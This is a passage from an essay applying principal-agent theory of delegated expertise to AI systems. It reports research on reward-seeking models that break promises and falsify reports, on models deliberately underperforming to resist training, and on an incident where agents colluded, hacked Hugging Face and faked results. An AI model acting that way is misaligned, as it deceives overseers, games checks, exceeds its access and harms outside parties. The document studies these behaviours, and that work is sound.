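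But reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores highly, which may differ from what the developer intended. A model might therefore learn to aim for high scores. This is hard to detect, because such a model behaves just like one that aims to do what the developer wants whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model follows its grader or its users by changing what it believed about their preferences. They generated thousands of fake memos, articles and papers claiming, for instance, that OpenAI's graders reward one way of writing a loop in Python while users prefer another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. If each copy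 tends to write loops in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader rather than the users. Documents about the grader alone wouldn't have settled this, because a model that cared only about users might infer that users liked the same style.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, though it did less well with the model trained to please users.

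They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved from early to late in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. Choices between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to documents of this kind.

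In another test, the fake documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
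|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. The pattern was similar in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the one based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5.

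The evidence that reward-seeking rises during ordinary training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the rise with Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the fake documents didn't work well on it. Reward-seeking is therefore a possible result of reinforcement learning, but we don't know how common it is.

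Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a framework for explaining why some traits spread in training and others don't. The framework breaks the change in a trait's frequency into the separate training pressures behind it. The researchers checked it on several training set-ups.

Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If a developer runs 1,000 rounds of training on one kind of task, a habit that suits only that kind can be reinforced in every round. If the rounds are split evenly among 100 kinds of task, each such habit can be reinforced in only 10 rounds, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training,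 even if it is very rare at the start.

A pure reward-seeker is more like Gailmard and Patty's slacker than their zealot, because it works for reward and has no stake in the policy. The developer can get it to learn anything the grader can check, without offering it any discretion. The danger is that it might neglect work the grader can't check, as the health workers in Khan's study improved only at the duty that earned a bonus.

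Some AI systems could still care about outcomes or control, as the theory assumes. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or pursues it to avoid modification or gain future influence. Only the second kind resembles an official who studies because he hopes for more authority, and their tests can't distinguish the two. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several other motives close to reward-seeking are about as plausible and carry different risks.

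### Whether discretion is the right reward

A developer may be able to offer an AI system things that are easier to give than discretion, which Gailmard and Patty's legislature can't do. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI systems things they turn out to want that are easy to provide, such as reward, as long as the developer doesn't catch them acting dangerously. A system that already has what it wants gains less from taking power away from its developers. If reward is enough to motivate a system, the developer has no reason to offer it discretion as an incentive.

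In practice, competent systems do tend to get more work. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that a customer gives the next job to the copy of a model that completed the last one, and that a platform cuts off a copy that breaks a rule. But customers would come to rely on the more useful systems even if no copy expected the next job, wanted it, or knew it was competing.

An official stops learning if he stops expecting discretion. Selection by customers works even if AI systems don't expect discretion, so a developer that relies on it doesn't need to make credible promises to its systems.

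### Models that hold back in training

Reinforcement learning can't reward behavior that a model never tries. A model that understood this could avoid learning a skill by never attempting it, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. The model would then partly decide whether to become competent.

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, tested whether it can work. They used a training method that compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so the model has nothing to learn from if all the attempts get the same score. They taught Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, to underperform in various ways, then tried to restore its ability with reinforcement learning.

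In one experiment, a model that was told to do badly at a programming task recovered its full performance within 100 training steps. When it had been trained to do badly, it kept doing badly for more than 500 steps.

Another experiment used biology questions with four answer choices. A model whose rule was to pick a wrong answer improved from 25% accuracy, the result of random guessing, to more than 50%. A model whose rule was to pick the shortest answer didn't improve, even though it followed its rule only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the first model. The shortest-answer rule was better at preventing improvement because it led to the same answer, and so the same score, on nearly every attempt at a question.

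Jang and colleagues also trained a model to write faulty code only when the task mentioned software that safety testers use. It passed about 65% of tests without the mention and about 20% with it. A strongly trained version kept writing faulty code on those tasks throughout reinforcement learning, while performing normally on others.

But the developer has other ways to bring the ability back. It can train the model to copy examples of good work, which doesn't depend on what the model chooses to try. Ten steps of this raised accuracy on the biology questions from 80% to 98% in a version where the model could use a search tool, and about 100 steps on examples from a smaller, weaker model restored the programming ability. Another AI model could also tell deliberate failures from honest ones by reading the outputs. These methods should work less well for skills at the frontier of knowledge,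 where nobody has good examples for the model to copy, and for models that hide their intentions better than these did.

No one had trained these models to hold back for reasons of their own. To see whether existing models would do so, Jang and colleagues placed 12 leading models in a simulated test of virology knowledge and left files for them to find. With the most informative files, which covered the training, its consequences and how a model might respond, the models deliberately did badly in 23% of trials to avoid being changed. With the least informative files, they did so in 18%. More often, models thought about the training but didn't act on it. Jang and colleagues conclude that current leading models lack a natural tendency to resist training. However, 18% seems high for models that had only read about their situation in a file.

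Exploration hacking could therefore make two of the failed premises true again, because the system decides whether to become competent and the developer may not be able to produce the competence without its cooperation. But this doesn't favour a biased system. In the pollutant model, disagreement encouraged research because an agency that did nothing got a limit it disliked. A model that holds back in training benefits from doing nothing, since it keeps its present goals and hides abilities that the developer might use against it. The more it disagrees with the developer, the more it has to gain by not learning, while a perfect ally has no reason to hold back.

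A developer might try to win over a reluctant system by promising it discretion, as the legislature in Gailmard and Patty's model does with zealots. The hold-up problem would then be worse than it is for officials. Like a legislature, a developer can take back the authority it granted, but it can also retrain the system to stop wanting what it was promised. A system that understood this would have good reason to doubt the promise.

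### Effort at the time of use

A system can learn general toxicology in training, but not how harmful a pollutant that emerges later will be. To assess that pollutant, it still has to search the literature, run calculations and check its results. This is closer to the original model, where the agency had to investigate each case.

The user pays for the computing, so the system has no obvious reason to stop early. But the developer may have penalized long answers during training to save money. If thorough research would raise the system's expected score by 0.083 but the length penalty would lower it by 0.10, the system would learn to skip the research, as the perfect ally skipped the tests.

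The developer can fix this without looking for a biased system, either by cutting the penalty to 0.08 or by keeping the penalty and giving accuracy 1.25 times as much weight in the score. A legislature mostly can't change a human agency's cost of research or how strongly its staff are motivated, but the developer sets the equivalents of both.

A developer can reward good research only if it can tell good research from bad. When a project takes months, the grader may see a convincing report without knowing whether the system checked the inconvenient possibilities. The developer is then almost in the legislature's position, and a system that cares about the result is more useful than one that cares about its score. The original argument is probably most likely to apply to AI in such cases. The system would still have to dislike what the developer would do without its research, and an equally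 committed ally would still be better.

### Room to learn, and a reason to learn

AI systems can also learn after training, by keeping notes from earlier jobs and by trying things to see what happens. More discretion can make such a system more competent, because a system that learns by trying things has to be allowed to act while it is learning. This differs from Gailmard and Patty's model, where the zealot learns because he expects to have discretion later.

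Suppose the developer lets a system run some of the small trials from the section on advice and then set the limit. In that section, n trials left an expected loss of 1/(6(n + 2)).

| Trials allowed | Developer's loss, perfect ally | Developer's loss, bias 0.129 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.031 |

Permission to experiment helps equally whichever system is chosen, and the ally is better in every row. The value of discretion as an *opportunity* to learn is therefore no reason to choose a biased agent.

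Experiments can also do damage. If each trial causes the developer an expected loss of 0.001, the developer should allow a perfect ally 11 trials, but only four if the expected loss is 0.005. The developer should therefore allow more trials to a system it trusts to experiment carefully, which fits the second version of the ally principle.

*The Artificial Experimentalist* (Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns in this way. It works in Lenia, a simulated world in which patterns of cells grow, move and die. Earlier methods mostly set up a starting pattern and watched what happened. This system picks its own goal, such as making a pattern move in a certain direction, and adds or removes cells at each step to reach it. It found stable moving patterns more often than simpler search methods did, and people could then use it to steer patterns through a maze. It learned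 because it could intervene and because training rewarded it for reaching the goals it had picked, without any disagreement with its makers or promise of future authority. Mistakes in Lenia are harmless, but they could do harm in most places where a company might let an AI system experiment.

The distinction also affects how long discretion has to last. Discretion promised to motivate learning must continue after the learning is done, or the agent won't believe the promise, whereas discretion given for experimenting can end when the experiments do. A developer can let a system try things in a test environment, keep what it learns, and then restrict it again. If a legislature treated its toxicologists this way, it would discourage them from learning anything else.

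### For and against the analogy

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell defended the comparison between AI systems and human agents in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Just as an employer can't write a contract that covers every situation, a developer can't write a reward that does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a robot rewarded only for how quickly it carries boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot will knock it over. A human employee with the same instructions would walk around the vase, because law, custom and common sense fill the gaps in his contract. They conclude that AI systems will need some equivalent way of filling gaps.

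The o3 results fit this account, since a grader that checks only whether a task is finished doesn't check whether the promise to the supervisor was kept. *Alignment by Socialization* makes a similar point about test environments where an automated scorer always rewards completion, even when people would have judged differently.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson were more sceptical in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They found few economic models in which the agent is much more capable than the principal. They also warned that the results depend heavily on the details of each model, so they are hard to apply to new settings, and that the models usually assume someone can enforce the contract. A very capable AI system might not be subject to this enforcement.

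These views conflict less than they seem to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the theory to explain how an agent's behaviour can depart from what the principal wanted, and that part applies fairly well to AI systems. The case for a biased agent comes from a different part, which depends on who bears the burden of learning and what happens if nobody learns. Carlier and Davidson worried about details of this sort, and they are mostly different for AI systems.

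### How developers say they will extend autonomy

In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it expects to let AI systems take a wider range of actions on their own as its trust in their values and behaviour improves. It considers giving them irrevocable high-stakes power a much bigger step, which it wants to avoid for now where possible.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, is more contractual. Under the September 2025 version, a model should act on its own only within a scope it has agreed with the user. The scope covers which intermediate goals the model may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and which tools it may use. It also sets a time when the model must stop unless the user renews the arrangement.

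Both policies follow the second version of the ally principle, because discretion grows with the developer's confidence in the system's goals and conduct. Neither offers discretion as an incentive to become an expert. Both also let the developer take discretion back. Keeping that power discourages human experts from investing in expertise, but this should be a much smaller problem with systems whose training the developer has already paid for.

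However, a system that knows about such a policy and wants more discretion has a reason to appear trustworthy, whether or not it is. The developer then needs some way to tell whether the system is trustworthy, and the o3 results suggest that good behaviour in tests isn't enough to show this.

AI systems are already taking on much larger tasks. Hobbhahn (2026, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*) reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development in September, up from less than 1% in February. This figure measures how much work Claude leads, not how much it may decide without anyone's consent. But people can check less of each project as the number of projects grows.

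### What happens to the overseer's own skill

In the models, delegation changes what the agent knows but not the principal's ability. People who rely on AI systems, however, may lose some of their own ability. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied this in 2025 at four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use an AI system that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. They compared examinations that doctors carried out without the system in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

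The study covered 1,443 examinations and 19 experienced doctors. It wasn't a randomised trial, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed too. A three-month comparison also can't show whether the loss lasts or whether regular practice without the system would prevent it.

If the effect is real, delegation partly reinforces itself. Suppose a regulator can use her own judgement to narrow the right pollution limit to half of the scale. She should then let an AI system set the limit without restrictions only if its bias is below 0.144. If she relies on the system so long that she loses that judgement, the threshold doubles to 0.289. She would then accept a system she would once have rejected, even though it had not improved. She would also find it harder to notice its mistakes, and so to know when to take the decision back.

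## Discretion as a reward, and the incentive to seek power

The regulator in the last example lost control of a decision although no one tried to take it from her. But under the theory of costly expertise, some agents have a reason to seek control. An official who studies in order to gain discretion wants discretion, and he may find easier ways to get it than studying.

### What an agent gains from discretion

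Gailmard and Patty call discretion "a substitute for money, but only for zealots". The pollutant model shows what an agent who cares about policy gains from discretion.

When the legislature let the agency decide only if it had run the tests, and otherwise set the limit at 1/2, the tests were worth 1/12 + b² to the agency. The b² is the value of being free to choose. An agency that knew nothing would gain this too, since it could move the limit from 1/2 to 1/2 + b.

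The part of the incentive that made a biased agency useful is therefore a wish for control, which can also lead the agency to cheat. Suppose the legislature sees only a report on the tests, and the agency can fabricate a convincing one at a cost f. The agency now has three options:

- It can admit that it ran no tests, and lose 1/12 + b².
- It can fabricate the report, set the limit at 1/2 + b, and lose 1/12 + f.
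- It can run the tests, and lose only their cost, c.

When c is 0.10, an agency does better by fabricating a report than by doing honest work if f is below about 0.017. The agency with a bias of 0.129, which was the best choice when the legislature could see the tests, would then fabricate its report. The legislature would lose 0.100, more than the 0.083 it would lose by deciding alone. A perfect ally would never go to the trouble of fabricating a report, however much he cared about pollution, because he has nothing to gain from setting the limit in ignorance.

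### Shortcuts that the models rule out

In Gailmard and Patty's model, an official can increase his discretion only by learning. Their assumptions close off several other routes:

| Way to gain or keep discretion | Assumption that rules it out |
|---|---|
| Look competent without learning | The legislature sees who has learned |
| Hide a bias | Everyone knows what zealots want |
| Become hard to replace | The chance of keeping the job is fixed |
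| Break the limits or resist losing discretion | The official can choose only permitted policies |

The first assumption matters less in their model than in the pollutant model. In their worked example, if the legislature couldn't see who had learned, a zealot could bluff by staying on without learning and enjoying an expert's discretion. He would then expect a policy loss of 0.5. If he left, he would expect a loss of only 0.402, since his replacement might be a real expert, and he would earn more outside. Bluffing leaves him worse off because even an ignorant newcomer would have enough discretion to shift policy the way he wants. In the pollutant model, by contrast, an agency that doesn't bluff has to accept the legislature's limit.

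The most biased agencies have the strongest incentive to hide their bias. If the legislature knew that an agency had a bias of 0.5, it would set the limit itself, and the agency would lose 0.333. If the agency could pass for one with a bias of 0.129, it would run the tests and be free to set the limit, and its only loss would be the 0.10 from running the tests.

An expert also has an incentive to become hard to replace. In Gailmard and Patty's example, an expert with a 50% chance of keeping his post would give up as much as 0.146 in payoff to make it certain, about a quarter of what he gave up to gain his expertise. He might do this by keeping vital knowledge out of the files. Agencies can do something similar. Gailmard and Patty cite Daniel Carpenter's finding that an agency can build up its abilities until it has more autonomy than politicians granted it.

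An expert with wide discretion has little reason to break its limits. In the example, the legislature grants discretion of 0.9, and ignoring the limits would save the expert only 0.01 per period. With discretion of 0.5, ignoring them would save him 0.13.

Officials may even want limits that they can't break. In *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion*, Gailmard (2001) models bureaucrats who can subvert the legislature's instructions. How easily they can do so affects how much discretion they get, and he found that bureaucrats want subversion to be difficult while legislators want it to be relatively easy. This preference is about the rules in general, though, and an official who already has discretion would still like to exceed it when he can.

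### Instrumental convergence

Writers on AI risk have a broader argument for expecting agents to seek power. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different goals have reason to want some of the same things, a claim known as *instrumental convergence*. An AI system can't cure a disease or make paperclips once someone has switched it off, and it will usually do better at either if it has more money and computing power and nobody changes its goals. Many later writers treat staying switched on, having these resources, and keeping the same goals as forms of power.

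Counting outcomes shows why the claim is plausible. Suppose one path leads to a single outcome, such as shutdown, and another leaves a choice of three others. If we draw an agent's preferences over all four at random, its favourite will be on the second path three times out of four.

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They show that in environments with certain symmetries, the best plan for most reward functions (rules that score each state the agent might reach) keeps options open. The theorems describe the best plans, so they don't predict what a trained system will do. Developers also don't pick reward functions at random, so a result about most reward functions may not hold for the ones they choose.

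Even within the model, the option that gives more power isn't always the more likely choice. Turner and colleagues measure power roughly as how well an agent could do, averaged over many reward functions. In one of their examples, one step offers power of 3/4 and another 2/3, but the step with less power is more likely to be part of the best plan.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) proves a more general version that doesn't assume rewards of this kind. He defines power as the range of probabilities that an agent can give to different outcomes. An agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and more, and is almost certain to choose one that widens its options in every direction. Free information counts as power in the weakest of these senses, because an agent can always ignore it and act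 as before. So the expertise a legislature wants from its officials and the discretion it rewards them with are both sources of power.

Most real choices involve giving up some options to get others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict those choices. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one to 1/2, with the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that would be happy with three of the four outcomes prefers the first position, because ruling out the fourth guarantees it one of those three. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. We can't say which position agents will tend to choose unless we know something about their goals.

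The theory is more predictive when an agent could gain near-total control, which would serve almost any goal. Even then, how much risk the agent will accept depends on how well it would do without power. Suppose that without power it faces the four outcomes with equal probability, and that a failed bid for control brings the worst one. The agent that wants a single outcome will accept up to a 75% chance of failure, while the agent that is happy with three of them will accept only up to 25%. Tarsney adds that in a world of many rivals, where absolute power is out of reach and dangerous to pursue, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what agents will do.

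### What the critics dispute

Philosophers disagree about which goals are convergent. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also studies agents with randomly selected desires. It finds that rationality biases them towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their own desires, but according to Tarsney, Gallow doesn't count power-seeking among the convergent goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes even the claim about preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

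Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals. Money, for example, would help him achieve many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument that AI will disempower humanity must also show that many agents would pursue power, and would do so to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems of Turner and colleagues establish this.

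He also doubts that advanced systems would be as crude as the argument requires. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it will act during a task, as an incident described below suggests.

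### How the two arguments compare

Gailmard and Patty's zealot, like Bostrom's paperclip-making AI, wants power as a means to something else, and neither has to value power for its own sake. But the two arguments rest on different assumptions about what the agent wants and where its power comes from.

The delegation models specify the agent's goal, so we can calculate what discretion is worth to him and when he has enough. In the worked example, discretion above 1.1 is worthless to an expert zealot, because he would never want a policy outside that range. Instrumental convergence is an argument about agents whose goals we don't know. It puts no limit on how much power an agent might want, and we can't use it to work out how much he would give up to get it.

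The agent's power also has a different source in the delegation models, where the principal grants all of it, and only as much as serves her. In the argument from instrumental convergence, the agent may take power from anywhere, including from the principal.

An agent can also have power without depriving anyone else of it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings, and each would give way if another asked for something different. Each of them therefore has complete power over the order. Likewise, a legislature loses nothing when it gives full discretion to a well-informed perfect ally. The legislature's power conflicts with its agent's only when they want different things and at least one of them won't give way.

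The comparison suggests that offering discretion as a reward doesn't create the desire for it. A biased agency would want discretion even without the offer, which only lets it gain discretion by studying. The offer does affect which agents a principal ends up with.

### Who comes and who stays

Gailmard and Patty observe that the legislature in their model has created its own agency problem, because only zealots stay. Self-selection also begins before people apply. Gailmard and Patty cite David Baron's model of the news media, in which journalists with strong political views accept lower pay for the chance to slant their stories.

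The legislature can infer from the pay gap that an official values his position, but not why. Suppose some recruits enjoy being in charge and care about neither pay nor policy. They too would study and stay if expertise let them keep their authority. They would at first look like the neutral experts that civil service reformers hoped for, but they would have the strongest reason of anyone to hide their mistakes and resist losing authority.

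Each round of promotion raises the share of people who want authority for its own sake. Suppose one recruit in ten is like this, and these recruits work so hard for each promotion that 95% of them get it, compared with 60% of the rest. They make up 15% of those who pass the first promotion and 31% of those who pass three. This might still be a good result if they were also better at the job, but it's a bad one if they passed by looking better.

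An AI developer makes a similar selection when it chooses among versions of a model. The same calculation applies if the developer gives more autonomy to the versions that do best in tests, and if wanting access helps a version do well.

### Do AI systems seek access beyond their tasks?

Current models rarely seem to seek power in ordinary work. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven leading models 2,800 system administration tasks. They counted a model as power-seeking if it gathered resources, evaded oversight or resisted shutdown beyond what its task required. For instance, a model asked to create a read-only account for an auditor might also give itself unrestricted access to the machine. After correcting for errors in the automated judging, they estimated rates of power-seeking from 0 to about 5%, depending on the model.

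Azarm and colleagues found two other problems that were more pronounced: *specification gaming*, in which a model passes a test without doing what the test was meant to check, and resistance to changes in the model's goals. Gallow concludes that rational agents tend to preserve their desires, and the resistance fits that conclusion better than it fits a general drive for power. However, a model might also resist a change because it is trying to finish what the user first asked for.

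The models in this study could always complete the task honestly. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents cybersecurity tasks that many of them couldn't complete honestly. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw, which was impossible for perhaps 30 to 40% of the programs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, made contact through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

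The table shows the reasons Wijk and colleagues found in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most agents had more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the automated scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
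| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60%, the main aim was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30% it was to get solutions or other agents' records. This differs from early press reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, which described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions. The article also noted that Anthropic had reported similar incidents and that METR, an evaluation organisation, had documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

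On this evidence, most of the agents were trying to get a passing score and sought access because it might help. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, from a narrow and temporary goal. The 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials come closest to seeking power useful for many purposes. Two days after the attack peaked, agents obtained administrator credentials for the internal software store they had been using to communicate. Wijk and colleagues don't know whether the agents used the credentials.

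Other behaviour fits the theory less well. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, to learn something useful to the rest, even though self-preservation is the standard example of a convergent goal. One agent agreed to such an experiment after another told it that its attempt was already worthless and that the result would "save hundreds". Survival is valuable to an agent only as a means to its goals, and these agents seem to have cared about a goal that others could pursue without them.

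The agents also gained authority over one another that no human had granted. One agent took over a predecessor's research notes and began handing out work. While it was active, it issued roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it had real authority but no formal authority.

The agents also tried to fake competence. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had found them, so many looked for ways to make the records show a legitimate solution. About 7% of the transcripts contain a command or result that an agent had falsified, though as far as the investigators could tell, this happened only in small tests. This resembles the agency that fabricates its report. An agent with an impossible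 task could not succeed through honest work, however hard it worked, so fabrication was the only way to pass.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hacked account. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human. The agents' behaviour weakens Thorstad's appeal to language models' moral understanding, because they could tell that an action was wrong and still do it. It doesn't refute his main argument, since breaking into a company to pass a test is very far from disempowering humanity.

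The findings about motives are provisional. Wijk and colleagues couldn't question the model responsible for about 95% of the activity. To sort the transcripts, they relied on another OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, and they had no time to check its classification of motives carefully. They studied mostly a single week, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

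These agents also weren't working to earn more autonomy. The incident shows that AI systems will exceed their authority when doing so helps with a task, but it doesn't show whether promising them discretion would make this more or less likely.

### Can a principal avoid the problem?

A principal might look for agents who care about the task or her approval and don't want authority. But in the Hugging Face incident, wanting to pass the task was enough to make agents seek access they shouldn't have had. An agent who wants approval also has a reason to influence whoever gives it, as the agents did when they tried to deceive the scorer. The principal is protected when an agent wants the task done for her reasons. Such an agent would have reported that the task was impossible.

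She could also reward competence with something other than discretion, such as the higher pay in the model of Cameron and colleagues. Money is a kind of power too, but a toxicologist's salary won't buy him much influence over the pollution limit. An AI system that earned money or computing power could use either for almost any goal, so a reward with only one use is safer.

The remaining option is to keep discretion narrow and revocable. Revocability limits the damage an agent can do, but it also discourages him from learning and gives him something to resist. Narrow limits also give him more to gain by breaking them. Suppose the zealot in Gailmard and Patty's example expects a penalty of 0.05 for breaking his limits. He obeys if his discretion is 0.9, because breaking them gains him only 0.01, but not if it is 0.5, because he then gains 0.13. A principal who narrows her agent's discretion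 must therefore be able to enforce the limits more strictly.

That may be hardest with the most capable AI systems. Knowing how to break into computers helps an AI agent escape the computer that confines it, whereas knowing how a pollutant harms the lungs doesn't help a toxicologist evade a statute. A principal must also notice when an agent breaks its limits. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.
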